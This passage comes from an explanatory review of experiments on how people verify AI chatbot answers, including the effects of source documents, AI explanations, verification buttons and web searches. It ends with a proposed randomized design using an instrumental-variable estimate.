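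The order of the two rounds is a more serious weakness. Everyone first judged the answers without Google results, so the improvement on right answers could come from a second look. A group that judged them without Google results both times would have shown how much a second look helps. There were also only two wrong answers, so one badly worded search result could change the outcome for half of them.

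Huang and Hong also report that people who clicked more links rejected more wrong answers (*r* = 0.63) and accepted fewer of them (*r* = −0.63). These are the same finding, because each person saw two wrong answers and either accepted or didn't accept each one. With 15 people, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. It also compares different people, and those who clicked more may have been more careful in other ways.

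#### Source documents, passages and AI explanations

A larger experiment gives better evidence about what kind of material helps. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 162 people into three groups of 54. Everyone judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article as a PDF, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an AI's explanation.

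The researchers report overall accuracy and how often people accepted an answer, but give the accuracy on wrong answers only in a chart. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, it is possible to work out the missing figures. Let *A* be overall accuracy and *C* the share of all answers that people accepted. The share of wrong answers that people accepted is then

(0.3 + *C* − *A*) / 0.6.

For the group with AI explanations, that is (0.3 + 0.865 − 0.808) / 0.6, or about 60%, so they caught the other 40%. The last two columns come from this kind of calculation:

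| Evidence | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made very different mistakes. People who saw AI explanations accepted nearly every right answer and missed most of the wrong ones. People who saw passages caught twice as many wrong answers but rejected more right ones, perhaps because the passages didn't always contain the relevant detail. All three groups were about equally confident, so the people who saw AI explanations didn't notice how many wrong answers they were missing.

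The kind of evidence made little difference to accuracy for short answers, such as where a study took place. But for lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with AI explanations.

This is weaker evidence against using one AI to check another than it first seems, because Irons and colleagues asked the AI to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes explained why an answer was incorrect anyway. Participants were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought it was correct. The AI was also GPT-OSS:20b, a small model that is much weaker than today's best chatbots. Someone who asks a current chatbot whether a claim is true, without asking it to defend the claim, should get better help. The experiment does show how willing people are to believe an AI's argument for a wrong answer.

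The study also can't show how much checking helps compared with not checking. The researchers excluded responses to articles where participants had barely opened the evidence, so nearly everyone in the results had looked at some. A fourth group with no evidence would have provided the comparison.

#### Sources under the answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for ordinary source links, which made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. The researchers add that irrelevant sources or broken links presumably wouldn't help.

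In the Alzheimer's experiment, by contrast, people with Google results accepted more answers, both right and wrong. The evidence they saw may explain the difference. Readers can reject a wrong answer when a source clearly contradicts it, but a page that mentions tremor and dementia together can seem to confirm it. The effect of showing sources also differs from the effect of checking them, since a reader may become more suspicious of a strange claim on seeing that it rests on an unknown website, without opening the page.

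### Experiments that encourage people to check

Instead of choosing the evidence, a researcher can give people a tool or an instruction and see whether they become more accurate.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try what participants thought was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers tested two versions of the assistant, one more conversational than the other, under four verification conditions: an icon warning of possible errors, a verification button people had to click, a verification button they could choose to click, and no verification option. Each of the eight combinations had about 60 people.

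According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an article from Penn State, trust fell only among people who clicked a button. The icon alone didn't make people more sceptical. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked.

The people who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start, so clicking may not have caused their lower trust. The required button avoids this problem because people were assigned to it at random. Comparing everyone who had the required button with everyone who had no option would estimate the effect of being made to check, but the published summaries don't give separate results for each button.

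Liao and Sundar also measured how credible people found the information, not how well they told true from false. Because all of the information was false, a button that made people distrust everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them find errors. A study could distinguish these effects only if the assistant gave some people correct information.

#### Checking with a chatbot nearby

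Sunnie Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment on medical questions suggests that a chatbot can discourage the checks people would otherwise make. As Yazan and colleagues summarise it, people with access to an AI checked other sources less and answered less accurately overall than people without it. Searching the web reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but not enough to close the gap.

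The difference between the groups is weaker evidence about current chatbots, which answer medical questions much better than the chatbots of that time. The benefit of searching is less certain even for those older ones, because participants chose whether to search, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't.

#### When searching makes people believe falsehoods

Checking can also make people less accurate. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Aslett and colleagues, who ran five experiments on false news. Searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. If these are relative increases, and 30 out of 100 people would believe a false article without searching, about 36 would believe it after searching. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

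These experiments were about news articles and search engines, not chatbots. False news is unusually difficult to check because the websites that mention it may be the ones spreading it. Searching for Mallory is easier, since there are thousands of reliable pages about Everest and hardly anyone has a reason to lie about it. A chatbot's false claim may resemble either case. If the chatbot invented a Nobel laureate, a searcher will find no trace of that person on the web, but if it repeated a rumour from a website, the searcher will probably find similar websites.

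The effect of checking on accuracy depends on the evidence people find, and it can differ between true and false claims. Huang and Hong's participants accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, which an average over both would have hidden.

### Separating checking from the people who check

A better experiment would vary how often people check while keeping the people and the claims the same. A researcher could write a true and a false version of every claim and ask 200 people to judge twelve claims each. For each person, the software would randomly choose six claims to show with the request "Please look this up before you answer." The other six would come with a request of the same length that doesn't mention checking, such as "Please take a moment before you answer." Participants could use any source. The researcher would log their page visits and ask at the end whether they had checked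 each claim on another device.

Because chance decides which claims come with the request to check, those claims are no harder than the rest, and the same people judge both. Suppose the results are:

| Request | Claims checked | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Look this up | 70% | 74% |
| Take a moment | 30% | 66% |

The request to check raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. This figure is useful to a company that is thinking of adding such a request to its chatbot, but it understates the benefit of a check, because many people ignored the request and some would have checked anyway. The request produced 40 extra checks and 8 extra right answers per 100 claims. Dividing one by the other gives

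(74 − 66) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 20 percentage points

as the estimated effect of a check, for the claims that people checked only because of the request. Statisticians call this an instrumental variable estimate.

The division depends on two assumptions. First, the request must affect accuracy only by making people check. The other claims therefore need a request too, or some of the 8 points could come from people reading more slowly. Second, the request must not put anyone off checking. If people feel patronised and check less, the estimate will be wrong.

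Two hundred people would give about 1,200 answers to true claims and 1,200 to false ones, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of 7 or 8 points for each kind of claim. But if the request increased checking by only 10 points, even a large benefit from each check would produce a difference too small to detect. Artemenko and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy didn't increase checking, so a direct request is probably a better choice than a small bonus.

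The same experiment could show how much of habitual checkers' advantage comes from checking. A week before the task, participants would fill in the verification part of Lau and colleagues' questionnaire. During the task, a random half would give a first answer to each claim from memory, then have the chance to check it and give a final answer. If people with high verification scores gave more accurate first answers, knowledge or judgement would explain that part of their advantage. If they were more accurate only after checking, Lau and colleagues' interpretation would have much better support. The other half would answer only once, to show whether committing to a first answer makes people reluctant to change it.
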